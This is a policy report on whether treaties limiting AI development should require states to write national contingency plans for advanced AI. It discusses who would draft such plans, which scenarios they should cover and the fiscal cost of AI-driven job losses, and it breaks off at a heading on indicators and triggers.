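# National Contingency Plans for Advanced AI as a Treaty Obligation

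## The proposal and the agreement it would belong to

A contingency plan sets out what an organisation will do if a particular event occurs, and who will do it. Governments keep such plans for floods, epidemics and reactor accidents. A national contingency plan for advanced AI would cover the arrival of AI that can do at least most of the cognitive work people do. A domestic plan would deal with the effects inside the country, such as sudden job losses, and an international plan would deal with how the state will act toward other states once such AI exists.

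A government can write both on its own initiative. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, raised the possibility of making them part of a treaty. The paper, which Lennart Finke of ETH Zürich presented at a machine-learning workshop in Seoul, covers the plans in three sentences and is mostly about when an international agreement that holds AI development back should let it go forward again.

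### A cap on training compute

An agreement to limit AI is a treaty under which states, called signatories, restrict AI development. The most common proposed restriction is a cap on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. During training, computers adjust the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, until its output improves. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP) and is a rough guide to how capable the model will be.

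In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty of this kind for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would probably end in catastrophe. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, a narrower category than advanced AI. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Compute is easier to monitor because large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and watch.

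Under the MIRI draft, signatories ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the state must report the code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing on site. Runs below 10²² FLOP, about what 16 Nvidia H100 chips can do in a week, need no permission. According to MIRI's *Summary*, developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the cap, when MIRI published the draft.

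A cap on compute slows AI progress without stopping it, because better algorithms and data produce more capability from the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model trained at the cap after five years would match one trained when the cap began with 243 (3⁵) times as much compute. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. Finke assumes only the cap, accepts that development will continue under it, and expects that states would leave people free to use AI at least as powerful as today's. Advanced AI could then arrive while the limits were still in force, and a government that put off planning until someone proposed loosening them might be too late.

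### Why the limits would loosen

According to Finke, most proposals to limit AI include an eventual end to the limits, because the limits also deprive the world of whatever good the prevented AI would have done. Among the exceptions, Finke cites one author who holds that certain levels of capability should never exist. An agreement built on that view would make its limits permanent.

Signatories can loosen a numerical cap simply by raising the number, and raising it far enough would effectively end the agreement. Finke envisions a series of gradual increases, each allowed only once a specified "relaxation condition" holds. Choosing these conditions is the hard part, and older treaties offer little help. Finke reviewed nine, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement on climate, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole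 treaty. Their exit clauses mainly govern how a single dissatisfied state may leave.

### The three sentences

One group of conditions in the paper concerns preparedness, Finke's word for everything that lowers the risk from AI, from safety research to society's ability to absorb shocks. Most of these possible conditions concern the technology. One might require approval from a council of experts. Another might require a developer to show a capable model that paid testers cannot trick into harmful output within a set time. A third might require a capable model whose outputs researchers can explain completely.

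Finke then turns to preparedness outside the laboratory. Because sufficiently advanced AI could displace workers rapidly or disrupt international relations, Finke argues that states would gain from drawing up "contingency plans for advanced AI as it relates to their internal affairs". Finke also thinks it would help if they were to "publish plans on how they will act internationally" once such AI exists. If the treaty based a relaxation condition on such plans, that condition "might necessitate submission of a report in a specified format by each signatory".

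Finke thinks states would do well to have national contingency plans but does not propose making them mandatory. The paper presents them only as a possible treaty condition, and its next paragraph begins, "We do not recommend specific conditions here out of those sketched above." Finke adds that no condition on the list would be enough by itself to remove the risks. In the closing recommendation, Finke leaves the choice of conditions to a new organisation and the signatories, requiring only that the conditions address certain dangers, including "catastrophic societal developments".

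Finke asks states to publish the international plan but only to develop the domestic one. The wording also leaves unclear whether the report would contain both plans in full, a summary, or only a statement that they exist, and who would read it. Taken literally, the condition requires only submission, so a signatory could meet it by submitting an empty plan.

### The assumptions behind the suggestion

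Finke assumes that the members of NATO and China sign, while some states with a much weaker but still real ability to build frontier AI stay outside. Finke thinks the signatories would more likely pressure every such state into joining, but uses this pessimistic case because Finke wants to show that the agreement holds up even if they fail. The United States leads China by about seven months. The signatories fear AI roughly as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and they also expect it to raise economic growth substantially and for a long time.

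Enforcement of the agreement would be weak. Some researchers have proposed that signatories hold the keys to each other's AI chips, so that any of them could stop a violator. Finke hopes for such a mechanism but assumes that it does not exist. Without it, the great powers would face only minor material pressure to comply, and they would do so mainly to protect their reputations. Reputation matters most if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which Finke considers uncertain.

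These assumptions matter more for the plans than the paper makes clear. If states comply mainly to protect their reputations, a published international plan has some force because other governments can compare it with what the state later does, but a confidential domestic plan has none unless someone outside the government can read it. States outside the agreement owe no plan, although they are a large part of what an international plan would have to address. Finke's representative case of a state wanting to withdraw begins when one of these outsiders, previously far behind, acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and is suddenly on roughly equal footing with the leaders.

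The assumption about fear looks furthest from present politics. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for an agreement like theirs did not yet exist, and that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt.

### How the limits end in the MIRI draft

The MIRI treaty has no test for lifting the limits. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. An Executive Council, which at first includes only the United States and China, has the power to amend it and decides by consensus. A technical body can propose changes to the compute thresholds, but either country can veto them. The limits would therefore end when both governments agreed to end them, for whatever reasons they chose.

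Scher and colleagues discuss those reasons in the report that accompanies the treaty, and they hedge there. Conditions for lifting the restrictions "may include":

- a strong field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a record, over years, of solving its problems;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI;
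- a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with caution.

Scher and colleagues add that world leaders may also wish to require that particular problems be solved or mitigated, and they name unemployment, concentration of power, geopolitical destabilisation and misuse. Unemployment and geopolitical destabilisation are close to the two worries that led Finke to propose national plans, but Finke would require only a document about a problem, not that the problem be at least reduced. A review body can quickly confirm that it has received a document. Agreeing that unemployment is under control could take years, though it would be much better evidence of whether the world was ready.

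None of the fifteen articles, as MIRI summarises them, requires a state to have a contingency plan. Each signatory must give the technical body a register of its larger chip clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. It must also announce transfers of AI chips two weeks ahead and set up or empower a domestic agency to enforce the limits on research. These duties concern what a state has and is doing now, not what it would do if the agreement failed or advanced AI appeared anyway. The closest thing to planning is a recommendation for "scenario-based incident response capabilities", but it appears in an appendix on steps governments could take today and is not part of the treaty. Still, the technical body would already receive chip registers at least four times a year, so it could collect national plans without much extra administration.

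### Treaties that exist

No treaty in force appears to oblige states to plan for advanced AI. The Council of Europe (2026) describes its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence as the first legally binding treaty aimed at keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. In October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union.

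A newer agreement dates from July 2026, when 29 countries, including China, Russia and Indonesia, founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives its aims as international cooperation and global governance, to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair". It mentions no duty on members to prepare plans. A draft treaty from 2023 does include an explicit clause on emergency plans.

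The two countries that matter most for any cap have a dialogue. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The statements from both governments, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, contain no limits and no planning duty. (The American text speaks of "Super Intelligence", but that is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.)

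### Three forms the duty could take

Finke's relaxation condition is one way to turn the plans into an obligation. The plans could also be a standing duty within an agreement to limit AI, due on a fixed schedule whatever happens to the cap, or a duty in a separate treaty that sets no limits. The choice matters most for governments that oppose limits, as the American government does, at least in public. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that Trump was rejecting guardrails even as the talks with China continued.

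Under a relaxation condition, such a government must first accept the limits it objects to. Once it joins, it has a strong incentive to plan, or at least to file a report, because the sooner it files, the sooner the cap can rise. Its report will therefore probably be quick and possibly thin. A signatory that likes the limits has an incentive to delay. Because Finke's wording calls for a report from each signatory, one government could keep the cap in place by never finishing its own.

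Under a standing duty, an opponent of limits must still accept the cap and gets nothing in return for planning. If it doesn't plan, it mostly risks its reputation, and the climate record suggests that this is a weak incentive. Finke notes that only 57 of the 194 parties to the Paris Agreement had submitted new national climate plans by September 2025, although the plans were due in February. A standing duty would, however, produce plans early, so they would be available if the agreement collapsed or algorithmic progress outpaced the cap.

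A separate planning treaty would require the least of governments. They would have to commit some staff time, publish an account of their intentions abroad, and admit that advanced AI is worth planning for, but they would not have to limit how much AI their companies may build. States that refuse a cap could therefore sign it, which would fill part of the gap left by Finke's outsiders. The obvious weakness is that the plans would have no consequences, since there would be no cap to raise in exchange for them.

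The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer is a partial precedent. Its parties committed mainly to research and accepted no binding cuts in emissions. The Montreal Protocol, which set binding restrictions, followed two years later. Supporters of limits on AI will find that sequence encouraging, but a government that opposes such limits may take it as a reason not to sign even a treaty about plans.

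## Who does the planning and which situations to plan for

Whichever form the duty takes, each government has to assign someone to write the plans. Most of what the writer needs will have to come from other ministries. A domestic plan needs figures from the treasury and the labour ministry, and commitments from the police, hospitals and electricity companies. An international plan needs the foreign and defence ministries to agree. A government could give the job to a temporary task force at the centre of government, to its defence ministry, or to the office that already plans for floods and epidemics. In the United States, the president has created a task force and Congress has ordered the creation of a defence committee.

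### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI in general. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists as members the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, Fortune, 2026). The main argument for planning at the centre is that few departments could ignore a request from such a body.

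The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. The period began on 15 October, when members adopted a charter at their first official meeting, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. A contingency plan would have to go a step further. If the report concluded that AI agents could soon attack the power grid, for example, a plan would have to name the official who may order a data centre to shut down.

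At that meeting, members also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It will deal with the security of computer systems and essential services, with biological risks and uses of AI that could be either civilian or military, and with "model control and accountability". The list omits job losses and relations with other states, the two worries behind Finke's suggestion. The task force could still address them in its own report, and the Treasury secretary is there to raise at least one of them. Clayton also wants to prevent overregulation that stifles innovation, according to *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

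The most concrete results so far are company promises. In September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House, and in December they agreed to dates for carrying it out. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the dates are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

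A less conspicuous project is probably more useful to a contingency planner. Michael is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). Many of the triggers in a plan would depend on such warnings. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting, so for now the warnings depend on the companies' goodwill.

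Placing the task force close to the president has drawbacks. Its members disagree about what, if anything, the government should do. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) describes one camp around the Treasury secretary and the chief of staff that has quietly encouraged some oversight, and another, including Sacks and Michael, that worries about slowing the companies down. Some of the people who would carry out a plan also seem to be missing. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps operators of critical infrastructure defend themselves, has had no part in the public discussion of the task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without the agency the group could have trouble working with those operators.

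Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, raised a related problem in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. He expects the six companies to form a body that regulates its own members and, if left to themselves, to measure only how far AI can develop itself, how dangerous its cyber, biological and chemical abilities are, and how controllable it is. None of these measures would show that unemployment was about to rise, so a planner who relied on the companies for triggers would get them for emergencies but not for the economy. Nguyen also wants the task force and the industry to agree on procedures for notifying the government of major incidents, which any domestic plan would need.

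A body with 120 days can write a first plan, but someone else must keep it current. Kupor suggested to Curi that AI regulation may be divided among agencies. If planning is divided too, one office will still have to coordinate it.

### The Pentagon's steering committee

The Pentagon's job is narrower and has a firmer legal basis. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), enacted on 18 December 2025, requires the defense secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The committee must write a policy for AI systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including systems that approach or achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI). The section does not define AGI, but most people use the term for AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work, which is close to the meaning of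 advanced AI in this report.

The committee's other duties cover much of what a contingency plan would contain. Members must analyse where the technology is heading over several time horizons, assess what adversaries may do with it, work out how people could override it, estimate the money and staff required, and develop options for defending against hostile use. They must meet at least once every three months. A report to the congressional defence committees is due by 31 January 2027, about two weeks before the task force's. It must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. This is already a workable way to report on such plans without disclosing everything.

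Every member comes from the defence establishment. The deputy defense secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and the rest are mainly the deputy heads of the armed services and senior Pentagon officials. (Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, belongs to both this committee and the task force.) The members know how to run exercises and keep secrets, but none of them is responsible for unemployment benefits or tax revenue. Other governments may also see an international plan from a defence ministry as a war plan. The section expires on 31 December 2027, so Congress would have to renew it for the committee to keep any plan up to date after that.

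### Resilience offices, and what other governments have assigned

Britain is an example of how a resilience office works. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires local bodies such as councils, police forces and hospitals to assess risks and keep emergency plans. In central government, each major risk has a lead department, and the Cabinet Office coordinates. This arrangement is useful for AI because much of an emergency plan does not depend on the cause. A hospital without electricity needs generators whether a storm or an AI agent cut the power. Technical knowledge of AI is held separately by the AI Security Institute, a part of the technology ministry that tests models. The 2023 National Risk Register classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running pressure rather than a sudden event. Contingency plans are mostly written for sudden events, so a chronic risk can easily end up without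 one.

The European Union has divided the work differently. Its AI Act of 2024 put the European Commission, through its AI Office, in charge of supervising the developers of the most capable general-purpose models and required those developers to report serious incidents. Policing, defence and most employment policy stay with the member states. The Commission could therefore collect many of the warnings but could not write most of a domestic plan. If the Union and its members all joined an agreement to limit AI, the drafters would have to decide which parts of the plan each would submit.

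China has added AI to its existing emergency system, at least on paper. The State Council, China's cabinet, revised the country's general emergency plan in 2025 and named AI safety among the risks it covers. Ministries and provinces are used to writing their own plans under that document. The Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, is mainly responsible for day-to-day control of AI services.

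Among smaller states, Singapore already has officials who imagine situations a government might need to plan for. The Centre for Strategic Futures, a foresight unit created in 2009, is in the Prime Minister's Office and helps ministries think through long-term scenarios. A separate AI safety institute at a Singapore university does technical research. Singapore's plan would deal mainly with AI built by foreign companies, so it would need fewer powers over developers and better information from abroad.

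A permanent resilience office looks best placed to prepare the domestic plan, provided the head of government orders the other ministries to answer its questions. Without that order, the office would probably be too weak. A task force can supply the authority for the first round of planning, and the defence ministry can contribute whatever must stay secret. The foreign ministry would have to lead on the international plan, but the resilience office should check it against the domestic one, because other governments will eventually notice if a state promises to share AI's benefits abroad while planning to keep them at home.

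### A small set of situations

A planning situation is a description of events that a plan must be able to handle. It need not describe the most likely future. A good set of situations should differ in ways that change what the government has to do, and three variables account for most of those differences. The first is whether AI progresses over years or within months, which determines whether a legislature can act in time. The second is whether one state leads or several do, which determines whom the government has to deal with. The third is whether people keep control of the most capable systems, meaning that they can correct them and shut them down.

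Three variables with two values each give eight combinations, which is too many for a ministry to work through properly. Four combinations are enough to include every pair of values from different variables once. Software testers use the same method to avoid trying every combination of settings. Only two sets of four do this, and the set below is better because it includes the worst case, a fast race in which control fails.

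| Situation | Progress | Leading states | Human control | What the plan must answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual spread | Years | Several | Holds | How to pay for lost wages and tax revenue |
| Troubled leader | Years | One | Fails | How to learn of accidents in another country's systems |
| Sudden lead | Months | One | Holds | What the leader promises, and what everyone else asks for |
| Fast race | Months | Several | Fails | Who can shut systems down before anyone knows whose they are |

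Each situation in the table would require different plans from different countries. In the "sudden lead" situation, the United States might have to plan both for leading and for China leading, while Singapore would only plan for the second. Most of the job-loss scenarios fit under "gradual spread", though a sudden lead could displace workers faster.

A working agreement to limit AI should make the two slow situations more likely, but cheating, outsiders or better training methods could still cause a fast one. If signatories raise the cap because the plans are ready, those plans should cover what happens once progress speeds up again.

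The treaty body should set a minimum list of situations for every government to plan for, and let states add to it. If each government chose its own situations, a cautious one would plan for the fast race and a less cautious one for a mild version of gradual spread, and both could report that they were prepared. The treaty body should also define some of the details, such as how many months "fast" means, because otherwise governments will answer slightly different questions and their answers won't be comparable.

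### Planning when forecasts disagree

Planners rely on forecasts for their assumptions about when to be ready, and those forecasts differ widely. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its timelines in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters involved now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development considerably. Before the update, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is an estimate of how much AI already speeds up research at one company, which is a narrow basis for so large a change.

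In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will transform the economy much more slowly, over decades, because people, companies and institutions take a long time to change how they work, however capable the models become. Their claim is mainly about adoption and the AI Futures Project's is about capability, so both could be right. The difference matters for planning because cyberattacks and military uses depend on capability and could come early, while most effects on jobs will come only after adoption.

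Suppose a government wants to introduce a payment for displaced workers, and needs twelve months to pass the law and another eighteen to build the system. It must start thirty months before the payment is needed. If the payment is needed at the end of 2027, the government should have started in June 2025. If it is needed twenty years later, the government can start in June 2045. Averaging these two start dates would not produce a useful deadline.

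Planners can get around much of this by comparing how long each measure takes to put in place with how much warning they will have. If there is enough warning, the government can prepare the measure and hold it ready. If there isn't, waiting for the trigger would make the measure late, so the government must either act now or do the slow part in advance. For the payment to displaced workers, the legislature could pass the law now, with payments to begin only once the trigger is met, and officials could build the system on a small scale. The trigger might be a specified rise in unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI, sustained for two quarters.

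Some measures are useful in all four situations and cost little, so they need no trigger. The government can name the official in charge, set up a contact at each large AI company who can be reached at night, and start collecting figures on how firms use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves recommend policies that make society more resilient, so a government can justify these measures without settling whose forecast is better. The case for more expensive measures does depend on the odds, but the odds need not be high. A government that gave the AI Futures Project's forecast only a one-in-five chance of being sound, and put the odds otherwise at zero, would still estimate a 7–13% chance of AI that outperforms top experts before 2028. Governments routinely plan for floods with annual odds of one in a hundred.

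Review dates deal with the remaining risk that a plan's assumptions become outdated. A plan based on the AI Futures Project's earlier assumptions would have needed a new timetable within weeks of the November update. Rewriting whole plans every few months would overburden a ministry. It would be more realistic to check the assumptions and triggers briefly each quarter, revise the full plan each year, and make an extra revision whenever a trigger fires.

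### Whether anyone can plan for this

A sceptical official could accept all of this and still think planning is hopeless, because advanced AI may differ from anything in the table. A detailed plan for the wrong situation can be worse than none, since it reassures people and commits money. Britain's pandemic plans before 2020, for example, assumed influenza, and the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

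Rehearsing a situation can expose powers a government lacks, even if the situation never occurs. RAND, an American research organisation, has long run exercises called "The Day After", in which players face a future crisis, advise the president as it gets worse, and then return to the present to decide what the government should have done beforehand. In 1995 RAND used the format for attacks on computer networks, with senior national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry as players. The scenario was a conflict with Iran around the year 2000, which did not happen, but the main finding depended very little on Iran. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Roger Molander, Andrew Riddile and Peter Wilson, 1996) reports that the players widely agreed that nobody in the federal government was clearly in charge and that the job belonged in the president's own office.

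RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises deal with artificial general intelligence, and one of the scenarios, Viral Uplift, concerns a biological threat. In 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, held an exercise on AI with Canada's Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and coordinates the departments. The office's participation matters because it can make a ministry responsible for a gap that players find.

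Britain's pandemic record also supports the reply, up to a point. In 2016 the government rehearsed a severe influenza outbreak in Exercise Cygnus, with more than 900 participants over three days. Officials learned that social care might not cope if hospitals discharged patients early to free beds. The government had not fixed this weakness when a different virus arrived four years later, and care homes were among the places hit hardest. A plan should therefore list every missing power that officials find during an exercise, the ministry that must supply it and a deadline, and officials should begin the next exercise by checking that list.

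## Planning for lost jobs, income and tax revenue

Workers who lose their jobs to machines need time to find others, and new kinds of work take time to appear. In earlier waves of automation, machines mostly took over routine tasks, and many people moved into professional and office work that machines could not do. Advanced AI could do that work too. It could also spread quickly, because a company with one useful AI agent can run thousands of copies as soon as it can rent the computers. A displaced accountant, however, may need years to qualify as a nurse. A government would then have to replace part of many people's income while collecting less tax on wages.

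A domestic plan has to set in advance which figures officials will watch, what level of those figures triggers each measure, where the money will come from and which agency will pay it out. Finke cites two studies for the claim that advanced AI could displace workers rapidly. One is mainly about wages and the other about consumer demand, so they would lead a planner to watch different figures.

### When automation outruns investment

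*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as machines approach the ability to do every task people can do. The model divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computation a machine would need to do them. People can do all of the tasks, while machines can do only those below a frontier that moves up the ranking as computing improves.

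Each advance in automation affects wages in two ways. It raises them by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, since companies need all the tasks done. It also lowers them by crowding workers into fewer tasks. The net effect depends on how much capital (machines, buildings and computers) the economy has. With enough capital, machines do all the automated tasks and workers stay scarce. With too little, some people end up doing work that a machine could do, and employers pay them only what the machine would cost.

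With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, the wage is

w = 0.5(1 − Φ)² / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²]²

where Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do and K is capital per worker. The formula holds while K is larger than Φ/(1 − Φ). Beyond that point the wage stays at 0.5. The simulations start with Φ at 61% and K at 4.6, and the formula then gives these wages:

| Tasks machines can do | Capital per worker | Wage (start = 100) |
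|---|---|---|
| 61% | 4.6 | 100 |
| 70% | 4.6 | 83 |
| 80% | 4.6 | 44 |
| 82% or more | 4.6 | 36 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 124 |

If machines become able to do 70% of tasks, workers' pay falls by 17% without new investment but rises by 24% if capital grows by half at the same time. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation. Investment takes years, so pay is most likely to fall when AI improves suddenly.

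They simulate four futures. In "business as usual", machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year, and wages rise nearly as fast. In two others, machines can do every task after 20 years and five years respectively, the range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in May 2023. Wages collapse before that point in both, after about three years in the faster one. In the fourth, AI quickly takes over a large share of tasks but a long tail of human work remains, perhaps for legal or cultural reasons. Wages also collapse there, but start growing again around year nine, once investment has caught up. A government in that position would need to provide expensive but temporary support, for perhaps six years.

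The model has no unemployment because everyone keeps working at whatever wage the market pays, so planners cannot use it to estimate how many people will need benefits. It also has a single representative household that owns all the capital. This household gets richer even when wages collapse, because output in the two full-automation scenarios eventually grows by 18% a year. Real households that live on wages and own few shares would not get richer. The model also has no government to tax the owners and pay the workers.

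The model's long-run results also depend on its other assumptions. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. When they let AI automate research, wages can recover after a collapse. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek concludes that scenarios this different call for policy that can adapt, which is a reasonable argument for triggers.

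### A tipping point in consumer demand

The second study, *Generative AI may create a socioeconomic tipping point through labour displacement* (Occhipinti, Hynes and colleagues, 2025), takes its theory from *The recessionary pressures of generative AI* (Occhipinti, Prodan and colleagues, 2024). In that theory, a modest amount of AI makes workers more productive, lowers prices and raises demand, which creates jobs. A large amount replaces workers, who then spend less, so companies sell less and cut more jobs. Between the two there may be a threshold beyond which the economy shrinks until the government steps in.

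They looked for it by simulating Australia until mid-2050. The main input is the capital-to-labour ratio, the amount of capital per hour of work, which had grown by 1.8% a year since 1995. The main output is underutilisation, the number of people who are unemployed or want more hours. If AI pushes growth in the ratio to 7% a year, underutilisation ends up at twice its baseline level, disposable income per person is 26% lower, and consumption is 21% lower even after AI has made many goods cheaper. At 4% a year, consumption falls by about 7%, though the range of results includes no fall.

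In a more extreme case, where the ratio grows by 11% a year and AI replaces about a quarter of all work, the study finds that Australia would have to create new jobs at 10.8 times the present rate to avoid a decline. The present rate is low, however. Using the values in the appendix to an earlier version, *In the Shadow of Smith's Invisible Hand* (2024), it works out at about 31,000 people a year leaving underutilisation for new jobs. Raising that to about 330,000, in a labour force of 14.6 million, would be very hard, but it is easier to imagine than "10.8 times" suggests.

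Two weaknesses in the earlier version matter more. First, its equations make spending depend on jobs but leave out the effect of spending on jobs, so the model shows demand falling without simulating the self-reinforcing cycle central to the theory. Second, Occhipinti and colleagues assumed several key curves. One of them has average disposable income fall by 20% when underutilisation doubles, so much of the 26% follows from that assumption. The uncertainty ranges don't cover these curves, because the team varied only a few other parameters. The team presents the study as showing that a threshold is plausible and doesn't try to estimate where it lies.

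The displacement is also not especially rapid, since the 7% scenario adds about 2.8 million underutilised Australians over 27 years, or roughly 100,000 a year. Finke's word "rapid" is therefore based mainly on Korinek and Suh's faster scenarios.

### The labour market at the end of 2026

Companies have so far laid people off much more slowly than in those scenarios. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 corporate layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that employers blamed on AI, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave, and Goldman's model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. Over roughly the same period, construction jobs linked to data centres rose 319,000 above trend, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.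 Lichtenberg reported in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman expects one more year of little hiring and little firing, and regards the wave of layoffs as delayed.

The effect may be easier to see in hiring. The Burning Glass Institute, a labour research organisation, and the group RAISE US estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict, a gap of about 4.5%. They think companies never hired the missing workers. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*).

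Economists who have looked for unemployment caused by AI have found little. Fairlie and Wu studied recent college graduates, the group many people consider most vulnerable, in the summer months, when their unemployment is usually highest (*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, 2026). The graduates' unemployment rate did not jump in 2026 compared with earlier summers, or rise significantly compared with that of older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who want a job but have stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion. An October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear sign of an effect on employment, according to EconoTimes (*Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026). The labour economist Guy Berger expects AI to cause painful changes in who does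 what, over years and probably decades, but is reasonably confident that it will not cause persistent mass unemployment (*Thoughts on AI's Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*).

AI may affect wages before it affects employment. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found that real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower in occupations that use AI heavily, with no detectable loss of jobs. The effect was largest among the lowest earners. These workers had unusually fast pay rises just after the pandemic, so some of the slowdown may have other causes.

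So far the evidence fits Berger's view better than it fits predictions of a collapse. But it covers AI that companies were still learning to use, and a contingency plan is meant to prepare for what might happen next.

### What 6% of jobs would cost

A hypothetical country has 30 million workers who earn 40,000 a year on average. Its 30% tax on wages brings in 360 billion a year. In one year, AI eliminates 6% of jobs, or 1.8 million. If everyone affected is out of work for a full year and receives half of their old pay, benefits cost 36 billion. The government also loses 21.6 billion in wage tax. The total is 57.6 billion, or 16% of its usual wage tax revenue.

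This would be faster than the job losses described in one prominent warning. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) reported on three levels of disruption that the AI company Anthropic had outlined for the United States. Losing one in five white-collar jobs over four years is a loss of about 5% a year, and white-collar jobs are only part of the workforce.

The bill changes with the speed of the losses and the time people spend out of work:

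| How the country loses 6% of its jobs | Time out of work | Highest bill in one year | Total bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the start of one year | 6 months | 28.8 billion | 28.8 billion |
| All at the start of one year | 1 year | 57.6 billion | 57.6 billion |
| All at the start of one year | 2 years | 57.6 billion | 115.2 billion |
| 2% at the start of each of three years | 1 year | 19.2 billion | 57.6 billion |
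| 2% at the start of each of three years | 2 years | 38.4 billion | 115.2 billion |

In the table, speed changes only the yearly peak. In practice, faster losses also mean longer waits, because more people compete for the same vacancies. Suppose employers can hire 900,000 displaced workers a year. If 1.8 million people lose their jobs at once, hiring them all takes two years, the average wait is one year, and the total is again 57.6 billion. If 3.6 million lose their jobs at once, hiring them all takes four years, the average wait is two years, and the total is 230.4 billion, four times as much for twice as many lost jobs. If the country loses only 600,000 jobs a year, employers can hire people as they lose their jobs.

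Falling wages could be worse for the budget than lost jobs. If everyone stayed in work but wages fell by 17%, as in the second row of the Korinek and Suh table, the government would lose about 61 billion a year in labour tax. That is more than the total cost of the 1.8 million lost jobs, and nobody would qualify for unemployment benefit.

### Indicators and triggers

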